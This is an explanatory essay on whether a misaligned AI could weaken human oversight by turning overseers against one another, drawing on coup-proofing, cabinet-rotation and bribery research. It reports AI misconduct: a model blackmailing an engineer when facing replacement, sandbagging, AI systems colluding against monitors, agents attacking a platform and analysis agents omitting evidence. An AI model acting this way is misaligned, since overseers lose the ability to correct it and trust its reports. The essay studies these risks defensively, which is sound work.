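# Could a capable AI weaken human oversight by turning overseers against one another?

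## Oversight as joint work, and what it means to divide overseers

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means checking what an AI system does and intervening when it causes harm or seems about to. With the most advanced systems, many people share this work. Staff inside the developing company test a model, managers decide where to use it, outside evaluators examine the company's claims, and governments can restrict it by law. An *overseer* is any person, team or institution with the job of checking an AI system and the power to warn about it, restrict it or stop it. Overseers have different information and powers, so most of them can do little until they believe what others tell them. Could a capable AI system weaken oversight by turning its overseers against one another?

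Suppose a company's testing team finds that a model already in use across the company conceals some of its mistakes. Only the deployment team can withdraw the model. Over the past year, that team has come to regard the testers as alarmists who want more say in product decisions, so it sets their report aside, as it did with earlier ones, and the model keeps running. Nobody has lied or taken a bribe, and the testers did find the fault, but the company fails to stop the model because the deployment team doesn't believe them.

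The company has a management problem if the ill feeling came from ordinary office politics, and a security problem as well if the model helped to produce it.

### Misalignment, trust and division

A *misaligned* AI system pursues aims that its developers and overseers did not intend. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, describe two ways such aims could survive training. The training may never penalise them, or the model may learn to hide them so that nobody changes them. They expect a misaligned system to resist restrictions whatever its goal, since most goals are easier to reach without them. For this to happen, the system only needs to plan well towards an unintended goal; it need not be hostile or conscious, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

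*Trust* between overseers here means the probability that one overseer assigns to another's report being both honest and competent. The deployment team might think the testers honest but careless, or competent but self-serving, and either opinion would lead it to discount the warning. One overseer can trust another without being trusted in return. Trust can also be too high as well as too low, since an overseer who believes every report will shut down many harmless systems.

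An AI system *divides* its overseers when its conduct lowers their trust in one another so much that they fail to act on a warning they would otherwise have acted on. A model could do this by accident, for instance by giving two teams inconsistent answers that each team blames on the other. A misaligned system that did it on purpose would be harder to deal with, because it could adapt when the overseers tried to repair the damage.

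### From observation to action

For a fault in an AI system to lead to a pause or a restriction, five things have to happen in order.

| Step | What happens | Trust between overseers that the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Someone notices the fault | None, if the observer sees the evidence directly |
| Report | The observer tells an overseer who can do more about it | The observer must expect a fair hearing |
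| Believe | The recipient accepts that the report is probably true | The recipient must think the observer honest and competent |
| Agree | The overseers with a say settle on a response | Each must believe what the others say they will do |
| Act | Someone pauses, restricts or withdraws the system | None if one overseer holds the switch, a great deal if several must move together |

The probabilities of the five steps multiply. If each step succeeds 90% of the time once the previous one has succeeded, a real fault leads to action about 59% of the time. If only the chance of belief falls, from 90% to 30%, that figure drops to about 20%, even though the testing and the off switch work as well as before. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why an audit of the testing and the switch could miss the weak point.

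Research on the security of oversight has so far focused on the individual overseer. In *Secure human oversight of AI*, a study led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) model oversight as a computer application and search it for points of attack. They adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: overseers need enough knowledge of the system (epistemic access), the ability to change what it does (causal power), command of their own actions (self-control) and the right motives (fitting intentions). Together, the two teams in the example met all four. The testers understood the fault, the deployers could withdraw the model, and everyone was sober, free to act and well-meaning. Ditz and colleagues' diagram of how information flows through an oversight system has a single node for the oversight staff, which sends reports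 up to management and receives instructions back. Their list of properties to protect adds confidentiality, integrity and availability to the four conditions, but does not include whether management believes the reports.

### Three levels of overseers

The chain of oversight can run within one company, between companies, or between a company and the outside world, and the reasons for distrust differ in each case.

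Review teams inside a company are the first to oversee its most advanced systems, because the company uses those systems internally before anyone else sees them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, recommends that each company set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The two would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety policies through technical monitoring and human review. Dividing the work this way means that more people watch the system, and also that one body may have to persuade the other of what it has learned.

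Rival companies oversee one another's systems, in a limited way, when one company's discovery gives the others a reason to stop. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme of this kind, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together after a failed test. Each company then has to take costly action on a competitor's bad news, and it may wonder whether the competitor has read its own results correctly or will really pause too.

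Outside evaluators and governments make up the remaining level, grouped together because both are outside the company and rely on it for much of what they know. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research investigated an incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the investigators estimated that about 700 agents took part, and major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The investigation also bears on the first step of the chain, because AI agents that helped to analyse the records repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. When overseers examine one AI system through another, they don't see the evidence directly, so the "none" in the table's first row no longer holds.

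A single warning may have to cross all of these boundaries. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario, a company's safety team discovers that its model seemed to cheat less largely because its cheating had become harder to catch. By then the government has placed more federal staff in oversight posts at each leading company, and Congress has required the companies to hand over their models for national security tests. A team with such a finding would have to convince the company's leaders, then officials, and perhaps competitors with similar models.

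### What division is not

Most worries about AI and oversight concern deception, in which a system misleads overseers about itself, for example by deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities. Deception attacks the first step of the chain, so the overseers see nothing wrong, and they may trust one another completely while all being mistaken. Division leaves the evidence in place but undermines overseers' trust in the person who has it. As a rough test, if the group would have acted had every member seen the evidence first-hand, the failure lay in how the overseers worked together.

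Bribery and coercion work on one overseer at a time. In the terms of Ditz and colleagues, a bribe corrupts an overseer's intentions and a threat takes away self-control. As some experimental evidence for threats, Dassanayake and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. Anthropic, its developer, has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in those tests. A bribed or coerced overseer has changed sides, whereas divided overseers can all remain loyal to their task. Still, capture and division can reinforce each other. Once a team learns that an AI system might have compromised somebody, its members have a reason to doubt every colleague, including the honest ones, and this doubt is damaging even if the system never compromised anyone.

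Dividing human overseers is close to the reverse of collusion between AI systems, because it keeps overseers from working together when they should. Some safety plans use AI systems to check other AI systems, and those plans fail if the systems cooperate against the people who set them up. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* argues that misaligned AIs in this position would search hard for ways to collude.

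Honest disagreement is the hardest of the four to distinguish from division, because the two can look identical from outside. For example, Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) claiming that its models could not scheme, or covertly pursue misaligned goals, well enough to cause severe harm. The argument assumed that AI systems inside the company would face oversight at least as strong as human employees do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes that assumption, objecting that the safety case describes the oversight only in the abstract and asserts its strength without demonstrating it. The review adds that the oversight is no longer an independent safeguard if AI systems help build the monitors and logs that are later used to oversee AI. Evidence could settle this dispute, since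 DeepMind could specify its oversight more fully or test it.

Experts disagree just as openly on larger matters. Rendall and colleagues report that they differ on whether people would be likely to detect a misaligned system before it took control. Overseers who never disagreed would make a poor group, since they would add nothing to one another's judgement. Disagreement becomes division when overseers stop judging a report by its contents and start discounting it because of who sent it. Because that change is hard to observe, the concept is open to abuse. A manager who dislikes a reviewer's findings could claim that an AI system has turned the reviewer against the company, and the accusation itself would lower trust.

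### Existing work on the problem

There appears to be little direct work on AI systems dividing their overseers. Dassanayake and colleagues list 38 manipulation techniques that a misaligned system might use on a company's employees, none of which covers turning employees against one another. The closest they come is a remark that an AI system might damage a company's safety culture by making adversarial relations with regulators seem normal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) deals with the declining judgement of people who supervise AI, which is a problem even for a lone supervisor. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2016 suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that an AI system could offer itself to foreign governments by promising them power. Such a system would be exploiting an existing rivalry.

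The closest formal treatment is Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. They ask why people whose livelihoods AI threatens do not unite, and they model the conflict as a series of battles between a movement split into *m* parts and an opponent split into *n* parts. If *s* is the opponent's relative strength, the movement wins the whole conflict with probability

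q(m) = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) in the special case where sm = n. With *n* = 10 and *s* = 4, a united movement wins about 60% of the time, a movement in two parts 39%, and one in three parts less than 8%. Unity does not always help, though. Against a weaker opponent, with *s* = 1, the same formula gives a united movement 90% and a movement in two parts 96%. Park and Tegmark prove only that complete unity is best once the opponent is strong enough.

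They then ask when members would agree to unite, given that uniting has a cost. A member refuses if

(b/c) × (q(m₁) − q(m₀)) / (e^r − 1) < 1,

where *b* is the member's benefit in each future period after a victory, *c* is the cost of joining, *r* is the rate at which the member discounts the future, and the movement would go from *m₀* parts to the smaller number *m₁*. People who think the opponent unbeatable refuse, because they expect to lose either way. So do people who think it feeble, because they expect to win either way. The second error seems the likelier one among officials at present: Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligent AI to dismiss it as science fiction.

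The model is suggestive for overseers, but it describes a different situation. In Park and Tegmark's account, AI companies and their backers divide workers who have already lost income to AI from workers who will lose it later. The number of parts also represents how scattered a movement's strength is. Overseers do not fight battles in sequence, and a safety team and a regulator can remain separate organisations and still stop a system together, as long as each believes the other.

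Political science has a longer record of people in power keeping others from uniting, much of it in research on coups. A coup is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of a country's elite to remove its leader. The political scientists Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. A ruler needs an army strong enough to defeat enemies, but such an army can also remove the ruler. No officer can do it alone. Plotters need other units to join them or stand aside, and those units will hold back unless they expect the attempt to succeed. A ruler who cannot make officers loyal may therefore survive by making sure they cannot rely on one another. Measures against coups, which scholars call *coup-proofing*, include rival armed forces, reshuffles of commanders and limits on contact between units. The comparison is imperfect,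 because an AI system does not command its overseers as a ruler commands an army. But coups are public and numerous enough for researchers to compare regimes that used a given measure with regimes that did not.

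## Rival security forces as protection against coups

In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) defined coup-proofing broadly, as whatever a regime does to keep its own military from seizing power. Quinlivan, an analyst at the US research institute RAND, studied how the regimes in Syria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia had survived external threats and internal tensions. Coups had once been common in Syria and Iraq. By Quinlivan's count, Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad seized power there in November 1970 and ruled until his death in 2000. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein became president in 1979 and stayed in power through two destructive wars, until a US-led invasion removed him in 2003. In Saudi Arabia, one family has ruled since the founding of the state.

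The three regimes had five things in common:

1. They filled the posts that matter most in a coup with people tied to the ruler by family, ethnicity or religion.
2. They built an armed force parallel to the regular army.
3. They ran several security agencies with overlapping powers, which watched the army and one another and had separate lines to the leadership.
4. They trained regular officers well in the technical side of their work.
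5. They found the money to pay for all of this.

### Parallel armies and overlapping agencies

A ruler who trusts only a small group cannot staff a whole army from it. Asad relied on the Alawites, a religious minority that made up 12% of Syria's population. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4% of Syrians, so if every Alawite man of that age had served, the regime would have had 13.7 loyal men per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000, and Quinlivan estimates that a conflict like Northern Ireland's requires up to 20. The Alawites could therefore police the country but could not also fill a large field army. Saddam's own tribe, at 0.1% of Iraqis, was too small for either task. Both rulers had to recruit soldiers they did not fully trust, and they kept a smaller, more loyal force nearby to protect themselves from those soldiers.

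Scholars call this *counterbalancing*, which means setting up armed forces outside the regular military's chain of command to offset it. The parallel force has to be loyal, close to the capital and strong enough to fight whatever disloyal units reach the seat of government, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. It also needs heavy weapons like the army's, so that officers planning a coup will take it seriously, and a way to reach the ruler without going through the defence ministry.

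Saudi Arabia guarded against coups in large part through where it stationed its rival forces. After a defence survey in 1974, the government stationed the army in new military cities near the borders and placed much of the National Guard in garrisons between the army and the capital. The Guard recruited from tribes that had stood by the founding king in a revolt in 1929. By the late 1990s it had eight brigades, nearly as many as the regular army's nine.

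Iraq's Republican Guard began as a small force in the capital, and Saddam increasingly staffed it with men from his home town of Tikrit. During the war with Iran in the 1980s, it grew from one brigade to twenty-eight, far more than Tikrit could supply, so it began to recruit from many communities and select for skill. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam formed a Special Republican Guard, whose job included protecting the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

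Syria had a more severe version of the same problem. Asad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, the largest parallel force in Damascus, with four brigades. When Asad fell seriously ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that Rifaat meant to replace him and called in other units whose commanders had personal ties to him. The two sides faced each other in the capital from late February to the end of March 1984, when the brothers met and Rifaat backed down. Asad later sent him into exile and reduced the Defence Companies to a regular army division. The rival forces had prevented a quick seizure of power, but one of them had also created the threat.

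Iraq and Syria also used rival security agencies to check one another. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the head of Iraq's only security service, came close to carrying out a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. Nobody else had the job of watching him. The regime then created more agencies, including a Military Security Service with 5,000 staff, enough to place agents in every army formation and at every level. In Syria, civilian, military and air force intelligence could each work at home and abroad, and perhaps three or four security chiefs had the right to telephone Asad. Quinlivan compares the arrangement to a market with several sellers and a single buyer. An agency that hid or missed a plot risked a competitor reporting it first.

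Quinlivan argues that training officers well can protect against coups because, although skilled officers should be better at staging one, they are also better at judging the risks. A trained officer who sees a parallel army near the palace will conclude that the plot needs several more units. Each extra unit means more people to recruit and more messages between them, which gives a security agency more chances to discover the plan.

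These cases show how rulers arranged rival forces, but they are weak evidence that the forces worked, because Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived and left out rulers who took the same measures and fell anyway. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, makes this objection to many earlier studies of counterbalancing, arguing that if every case is a success, nobody can tell whether the rival forces or something else kept the ruler in office.

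### Two ways a rival force could stop a coup

Suppose some army officers want to remove a president who has a separate guard. They need the guard's commander to join them or at least stay out of the way, and the commander might do neither, for two reasons.

One obstacle for plotters is a *coordination problem*, in which people who would act together fail to because each is unsure whether the others will. Officers of a single army meet all the time without arousing suspicion, whereas commanders of separate forces rarely do, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a Strategy Bridge essay on political scientist Erica De Bruin's book about counterbalancing. Plotters may therefore have to declare themselves publicly before they know who supports them. If they can agree widely in advance, De Bruin writes, they may not need to move troops and can simply announce that they have taken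 power.

The other is a *commitment problem*, in which people will not join an action because its winners cannot credibly promise to treat them well afterwards. The commander may know the whole plan and expect it to succeed, and still oppose it. A new government would have good reason to disband or demote a guard that the old president built and might use to return. The plotters can promise to leave the guard alone, but nothing would hold them to the promise once they were in power. Iraq's secret police were an extreme case. They had taken part in so many of the regime's crimes that, in Quinlivan's account, they could not change sides in a coup.

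The two explanations differ on what would help the plotters. If the obstacle is coordination, a secret and reliable channel to the guard's commander would remove it. The channel would achieve little if the obstacle is commitment, because the commander already understands the plan and dislikes where it leads. The plotters would then need to offer a guarantee that the commander could believe.

### De Bruin's test

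To find out whether rival forces protect rulers, De Bruin compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, from more than 2,200 sources including government documents, news reports and the memoirs of coup participants. The data record who supervised each force, how it recruited, what weapons it had and where it was stationed. These details let De Bruin distinguish forces able to act as a counterweight to the army from those that existed only on paper. The sample included both successful and failed coups.

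De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, reported that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced their armies with rival security forces. Army strength could explain this result if strong armies both succeed more often at coups and discourage rulers from creating rivals. But De Bruin found that an army's strength was only weakly correlated with coup success and with counterbalancing, so it probably does not account for the result.

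De Bruin then studied sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve that failed and four that succeeded, to see how rival forces had affected them. The 2020 book describes at length the attempts against Manuel Noriega in Panama, King Hassan II in Morocco and Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, among others. Commitment problems, including the threat that some forces would resist, were much more prominent than coordination problems. A more recent attempt fits the pattern. Jin's *Coup-proofing* recounts that when Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang tried to take power in Gabon in 2019, forces that normally answer to the interior minister did much to defeat him.

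The sample has only sixteen cases, and it is biased against the coordination explanation because it includes only attempted coups. Coordination problems could be stopping many coups at the planning stage, when plotters find they cannot safely approach the guard, and those plots would not appear in the sample.

If rival forces made it harder for plotters to coordinate, coup attempts should be rarer in countries that have them. De Bruin found no such association in the larger dataset. This is evidence against a strong coordination effect but doesn't rule one out, because rival forces might frustrate some plots and provoke about as many others by angering the army.

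### New forces, backlash and civil war

Rival forces probably do anger the army. De Bruin found that creating a new security force raised the odds of a coup attempt in the following year, and attributes this to resentment among regular soldiers. A ruler who creates one therefore accepts a greater chance of an attempt in exchange for a smaller chance that it succeeds.

The yearly probability of losing power to a coup is roughly *a* × *s*, where *a* is the probability of an attempt and *s* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If a new force changes these from *a₀* and *s₀* to *a₁* and *s₁*, the ruler is safer only if

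a₁ / a₀ < s₀ / s₁.

In an invented example, a ruler faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year, and an attempt has a 50% chance of success, so the yearly risk of overthrow is 2%. If a new guard lowers the chance of success to 30%, the ruler is safer as long as the yearly chance of an attempt stays below about 6.7%. The ruler's odds may look worse in the first year than later, because the rise in attempts that De Bruin measured came in the year after the new force appeared, while the force can keep resisting coups for as long as it exists.

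The danger also depends on what kind of force the ruler creates. De Bruin compared the types statistically and studied four rulers who set up new rival security forces in the 1960s and early 1970s.

| New force | Attempts in the following year | Ruler who created one |
|---|---|---|
| Popular militia | More likely | Modibo Keita, Mali (overthrown in 1968) |
| Intelligence service | More likely | None among the four |
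| Presidential guard | No significant change | Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana (overthrown in 1966) |
| Militarised police | No significant change | Siaka Stevens, Sierra Leone, and Fidel Castro, Cuba (both stayed in power) |

Nkrumah's fall shows that a presidential guard does not guarantee a leader's safety, even though such guards were not significantly linked to new coup attempts overall. The Strategy Bridge suggests, based on the four cases, that the type of force affects how aggrieved existing soldiers feel. For instance, a police force may look less like a replacement for the army than an armed militia does.

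Rival forces also make a failed coup more dangerous. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but De Bruin found that the risk is higher when a rival armed force exists. A coup is over in hours when one unit seizes the palace and nobody resists, but both sides may keep fighting if another unit has weapons and a reason to resist. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

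Keeping the best troops back to guard the ruler can also lead to civil war, even without a coup. Powell (2017) tested this on authoritarian regimes between 1971 and 2011. Heavily coup-proofed regimes were considerably more likely to have a civil war when the risk of a coup was high, and no more likely when it was low. Powell argues that a ruler who fears a coup hesitates to send the guard away from the capital, leaving the neglected regular army to deal with rebels. Iraq appears to have done something similar in a foreign war, keeping a division of the Republican Guard in or near Baghdad during the ground fighting of 1991.

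### Doubts about cause and effect

Rulers may create rival forces because they already fear a coup. If a president sets up a guard after hearing rumours of a plot and the plotters then strike, the data will show a new force followed by a coup attempt, even though the guard provoked nobody. De Bruin prefers the explanation from resentment but acknowledges that the evidence cannot rule out the possibility that the threat of a coup came first.

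Later research makes the worry more serious. Kyzym's *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) argues that dictators wait for the right moment to split their security forces because the army might retaliate. The study used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in counterbalancing after a failed coup with changes over the same period in countries without one. It found that failed coups led to a moderate but statistically significant increase in counterbalancing. Coups also tend to recur. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* associates a coup in the past five years with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher. One failed coup could therefore lead to both a new guard and another attempt, without the guard having caused the attempt.

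The bias could also run the other way. Jin notes that scholars disagree about when rulers coup-proof. Some find that they do it when the danger of a coup is high, others when it is low and they can risk offending the army. If rulers mostly wait for safe moments, a simple comparison would understate how much new forces provoke coups. Until researchers settle when rulers act, the rise in coup attempts after a new force is created is better evidence that the period is dangerous than that the force caused the danger.

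Findings also differ on whether rival forces deter coup attempts. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, analyzed a global sample from 1961 to 2000 using a selection model, which estimates whether an attempt occurs and, accounting for that, whether it succeeds. Powell expected rival forces to make it harder for plotters to coordinate and concluded that such measures deter coups, which conflicts with De Bruin's finding on attempts.

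Powell's detailed results narrow the gap somewhat. Jin reports that Powell found no significant relationship between the number of ground combat organisations in a country and either coup attempts or their success, but that the presence of paramilitary forces reduced both. How a researcher counts rival forces therefore affects the answer. Jin also cites a 2015 study by Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster, which found that coups became less likely as a country approached two equally strong military organisations and more likely beyond that point. Jin treats coup-proofing as something no single indicator captures, and estimates it statistically from several indicators for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005.

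De Bruin's finding that rival forces make coups fail has more support than any claim about their effect on coup attempts, but it needs testing with other indicators of counterbalancing. Gutmann, a University of Hamburg researcher who reviewed the book, wanted to see whether such a test would change the result. Gutmann had already concluded from separate work that counterbalancing does little to prevent coups.

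Holger Albrecht, a political scientist who studies Arab armies, doubts that any regime can be coup-proof, arguing that the underlying risk of a coup stays high even where rulers have taken elaborate precautions. Jin lists this work among studies suggesting that such precautions can provoke the army. On Albrecht's view, a long quiet period may mean only that soldiers who would like to remove the ruler have not yet had a good opportunity. De Bruin's results are compatible with this view, because a rival force that makes coups fail does not make soldiers any more content.

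### A stake in resisting

The main finding is relevant to any group whose members must act together against something powerful. The overseers of an AI system would have to decide together to pause or restrict it. They too might fail because they don't know one another's intentions, or because some of them expect to lose if the others get their way.

The deployment team in the earlier example, which ignored its company's testers, might accept that the fault was real if it met with the testers or saw the test results directly. It could still oppose a pause if it expected the testers to control its products afterward. To win the team over, the company would have to settle in advance who would decide what after the pause, and the team would have to believe that the arrangement would hold.

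Rulers also move officials between posts and limit contact between units. Limiting contact directly reduces what potential allies know about one another. De Bruin's evidence suggests that this ignorance is the smaller obstacle to a coup, and that rival forces stopped coups mainly because they stood to lose if the coup succeeded.

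## Rotating and dismissing officials

A ruler who controls appointments can weaken potential plotters without arming a rival force. *Rotation*, also called a reshuffle, moves officials between posts while keeping them in the ruling group. *Dismissal* removes them from the group, either one at a time or, in a purge, many at once. Both methods deprive an official of a power base, but colleagues draw different conclusions about their own future from a rotation than from a dismissal.

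### Effects on the officials who remain

A minister who runs one department for a decade learns its work, promotes its senior staff and earns their loyalty, all of which would help in a coup. Rotation undoes much of this, because the next post brings unfamiliar work and subordinates who owe the newcomer nothing. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) reports that the Russian official Sergey Naryshkin moved six times under Vladimir Putin, through the presidential administration, the cabinet, the lower house of parliament and the foreign intelligence service. The state loses skill when it rotates officials. The paper quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who observed that a dictator may move people out of jobs that suit them simply because it is safer.

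Unlike a dismissed official, a rotated one keeps rank and income and can expect another post, and so has something to lose if the ruler falls. Rotation could also make it harder for plotters to coordinate, since few officials stay anywhere long enough to build a circle they can rely on.

Dismissal gets rid of a particular rival, and fear may make the others work harder for a while. It also warns them that they could be next. Suppose a post is worth *V* to an official who keeps it, and the official expects to be out of it soon with probability *d*. A plot succeeds with probability *s*, bringing the official *W*, and costs *L* if it fails. The official gains by joining when

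sW − (1 − s)L > (1 − d)V.

With V = 10, W = 12, L = 10 and s = 60%, the left side is 3.2, so the official stays loyal unless the chance of dismissal exceeds 68%. These values are invented, but they suggest that ordinary turnover would push few officials into a plot, while learning that they will be dismissed could. At a cabinet meeting on 24 July 2023, President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger decided to dismiss the head of the presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tchiani, who overthrew him two days later.

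Baturo and Olar also expect dismissals to harm the economy more slowly, because officials who fear for their jobs avoid decisions that might go wrong, and policy stalls.

### Cabinets under 402 autocrats

To find out how the two measures relate to a ruler's survival, Baturo and Olar studied 402 leaders in 206 autocratic regimes between 1967 and 2020. The leaders' time in power ended in 321 exits from office. The data came from WhoGov, a dataset of cabinet members that covers 25,745 people in these regimes. Leaving out the rulers themselves, Baturo and Olar compared each July's cabinet with the previous year's and calculated two shares:

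- The dismissal share is the fraction of the cabinet that the ruler removed over the year, which they infer from the number of newcomers. (Their verbal formula, one minus the proportion of newcomers, would literally give the fraction who stayed, but the averages they report only make sense as the fraction who left.)
- The reshuffle share is the number of members who changed posts or came back after an absence, divided by the size of the cabinet.

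Anyone who left for good counted as dismissed, even if they had retired or died, because the dataset has few dates of death. Anyone who left and later returned counted as reshuffled. This second rule could bias the results towards the theory, since a ruler who lasts longer has more time to bring people back. Baturo and Olar's main results held when they counted those temporary departures as dismissals instead.

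In the median year, a ruler dismissed about one in seven top officials and reshuffled about as many. Rulers who stayed in power for more than ten years dismissed 18% of the cabinet a year on average and reshuffled 20%. Those with shorter tenures dismissed 32% and reshuffled 18%. Before statistical adjustment, long-lasting rulers differed mainly in dismissing fewer officials.

Baturo and Olar then used logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't. They adjusted for the leader's age and time in office, the country's wealth, growth and population, the type of regime, mass protest and failed coups. If *p* is the probability that a leader loses office, and *D* and *R* are the previous year's dismissal and reshuffle shares, their full model gives

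log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.597D − 1.465R + other terms.

A ten-point rise in the dismissal share goes with about 17% higher odds that the ruler loses office, and a ten-point rise in the reshuffle share with about 14% lower odds. The effects in the table below are larger because they compare extremes, such as a ruler who dismisses nobody and one who replaces the whole cabinet.

| Outcome | From lowest to highest dismissal share | From lowest to highest reshuffle share |
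|---|---|---|
| Leader loses office | Probability rises from 6.5% to 23.5% | Probability falls from 12% to 4% |
| Coup attempt | About 4.5 percentage points more likely | No significant difference |
| GDP per person | About 8% lower | No significant difference |
| Communist party leader loses office | About 40 percentage points more likely | No significant difference |

The evidence is more complete for dismissals than for rotation. Dismissals are associated with rulers losing office, and also with coup attempts and economic decline, the two routes by which Baturo and Olar expected dismissals to harm a ruler. Rotation lacks similar support, because coup attempts are not significantly rarer where rulers rotate officials more. Baturo and Olar say the benefits of rotation are either psychological or too fine-grained for their data to capture. Perhaps rotation makes coups fail without making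 them less frequent, as rival forces seem to do, but Baturo and Olar did not test that.

The last row comes from a separate test on politburos, the top committees of communist parties, between 1917 and 1991. The test covers 442 years of leaders' rule and only 34 exits. Reshuffles were too rare for a useful estimate, since Baturo and Olar could identify just 25 officials who had moved to posts of similar standing or returned after a short absence.

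These records do show how each member left, so Baturo and Olar could check whether any turnover at the top would produce the same result. Deaths in office had no statistically significant association with a leader's fall, and they take this as evidence that they are measuring dismissals properly. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the coefficient for deaths, 7.27, was nearly as large as the 7.47 for dismissals, but with a margin of error about five times as wide. With 65 deaths in the data, the test may have been unable to detect an effect.

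After a failed coup, dismissing officials was no longer associated with a higher risk of the ruler losing office, and reshuffling them was more strongly associated with the ruler's survival. A ruler who has survived a coup attempt knows that enemies exist but may not know who they are. In *What Happens When Coups Fail?*, Woldense (2022) studied how Haile Selassie, Ethiopia's last emperor, dealt with this problem. The study used 34 years of appointments of middle-ranking and senior officials. After a failed coup in 1960, the emperor relied on officials from the periphery to fill posts at the centre more heavily than he ever did before or afterwards. Woldense argues that the emperor was diluting an opposition he could not identify.

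### Mobutu, Gorbachev and the question of cause

Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) from 1965 to 1997, constantly rotated officials. In January 1967 he appointed eight regional commissioners, and by August he had replaced five of them. He reshuffled his cabinet 60 times. Former ministers often received lucrative business opportunities, and even corrupt or incompetent ones knew they might return to government. Nguza Karl-i-Bond, a foreign minister, received a death sentence in 1977 and returned to the post in 1979.

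When Mikhail Gorbachev took over the Soviet leadership, its officials expected to stay in office until they died. He moved a few of them sideways but mostly dismissed them, and he had few supporters to put in their place. In August 1991 the prime minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, learned that he planned to replace them. They attempted a coup, which failed but left him so weak that he was out of office by the end of the year. The plotters feared for their jobs, but they also wanted to stop a treaty that would have moved power from Moscow to the Soviet republics.

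The two careers fit the statistical pattern, but Mobutu's also suggests another explanation for it. He had eliminated his main rivals in bloody purges before he turned to rotation, so he may have been lenient because he was already safe. As with the creation of new rival forces, a plot already under way could lead to both the dismissals and the ruler's fall.

Institutions could also distort the comparison. Kroeger (2018), in *Dominant Party Rule, Elections, and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies*, argues that leaders of dominant parties cannot reshuffle ministers freely because they must keep their power-sharing promises to the party elite. Leaders whose power is more personal reshuffle more often. If dominant parties also help leaders stay in power, a simple comparison would understate the benefit of rotation.

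Baturo and Olar tried to rule out such explanations. Signs of a strong leader, such as having founded the nation or led a revolution, did not predict how often that leader dismissed or reshuffled people. The results also held when they controlled for lasting differences between countries, which accounts for a country's general instability but not for a plot that forms in a particular year. They also found that neither measure predicted whether a leader would die of natural causes in office. They argue that a hidden factor behind the results would probably have shown up in that test, but the test could miss a conspiracy, which can remove a leader without affecting the leader's health.

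They acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause beyond doubt, since no ruler dismisses officials at random. They also could not explain why some rulers prefer to dismiss officials and others to reshuffle them, so whatever drives that choice might also drive survival.

### Rotation as a safeguard against corruption

Honest administrations rotate staff for much the same reason dictators do. An inspector who deals with the same firm for years has time to befriend its staff or start taking bribes. In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular rotation in posts vulnerable to corruption. Customs services also rotate staff, and U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* describes policies of moving officers between offices at regular intervals.

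It is hard to tell from real offices whether rotation reduces bribery, because people hide bribes and governments tend to act after a scandal, when everybody is already being careful. So for *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) ran an experiment at the University of Bonn, mostly with students. Half the participants played firms and half played officials, although the instructions avoided these words and did not mention bribery.

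Each of the thirty rounds went as follows:

1. The firm could offer the official up to 9 talers, the currency of the experiment. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers.
2. If the official accepted, the official received three times the sum. There was then a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and leave the game, as a stand-in for getting caught.
3. The official chose between two decisions. The honest one paid both players 36 talers. The other paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

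In the bribery game Abbink used, a self-interested official would keep the bribe and decide honestly, because favouring the firm costs the official 6 talers. A firm that foresaw this would offer nothing, so bribery in the game depends on each side returning favours. In earlier sessions, 18 pairs of firms and officials had stayed together for all thirty rounds. For the new sessions, Abbink recruited 54 people and re-matched firms with officials at random in every round.

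| | Fixed pairs | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds in which the official favoured the firm | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per person per round, in talers | 29.59 | 32.22 |

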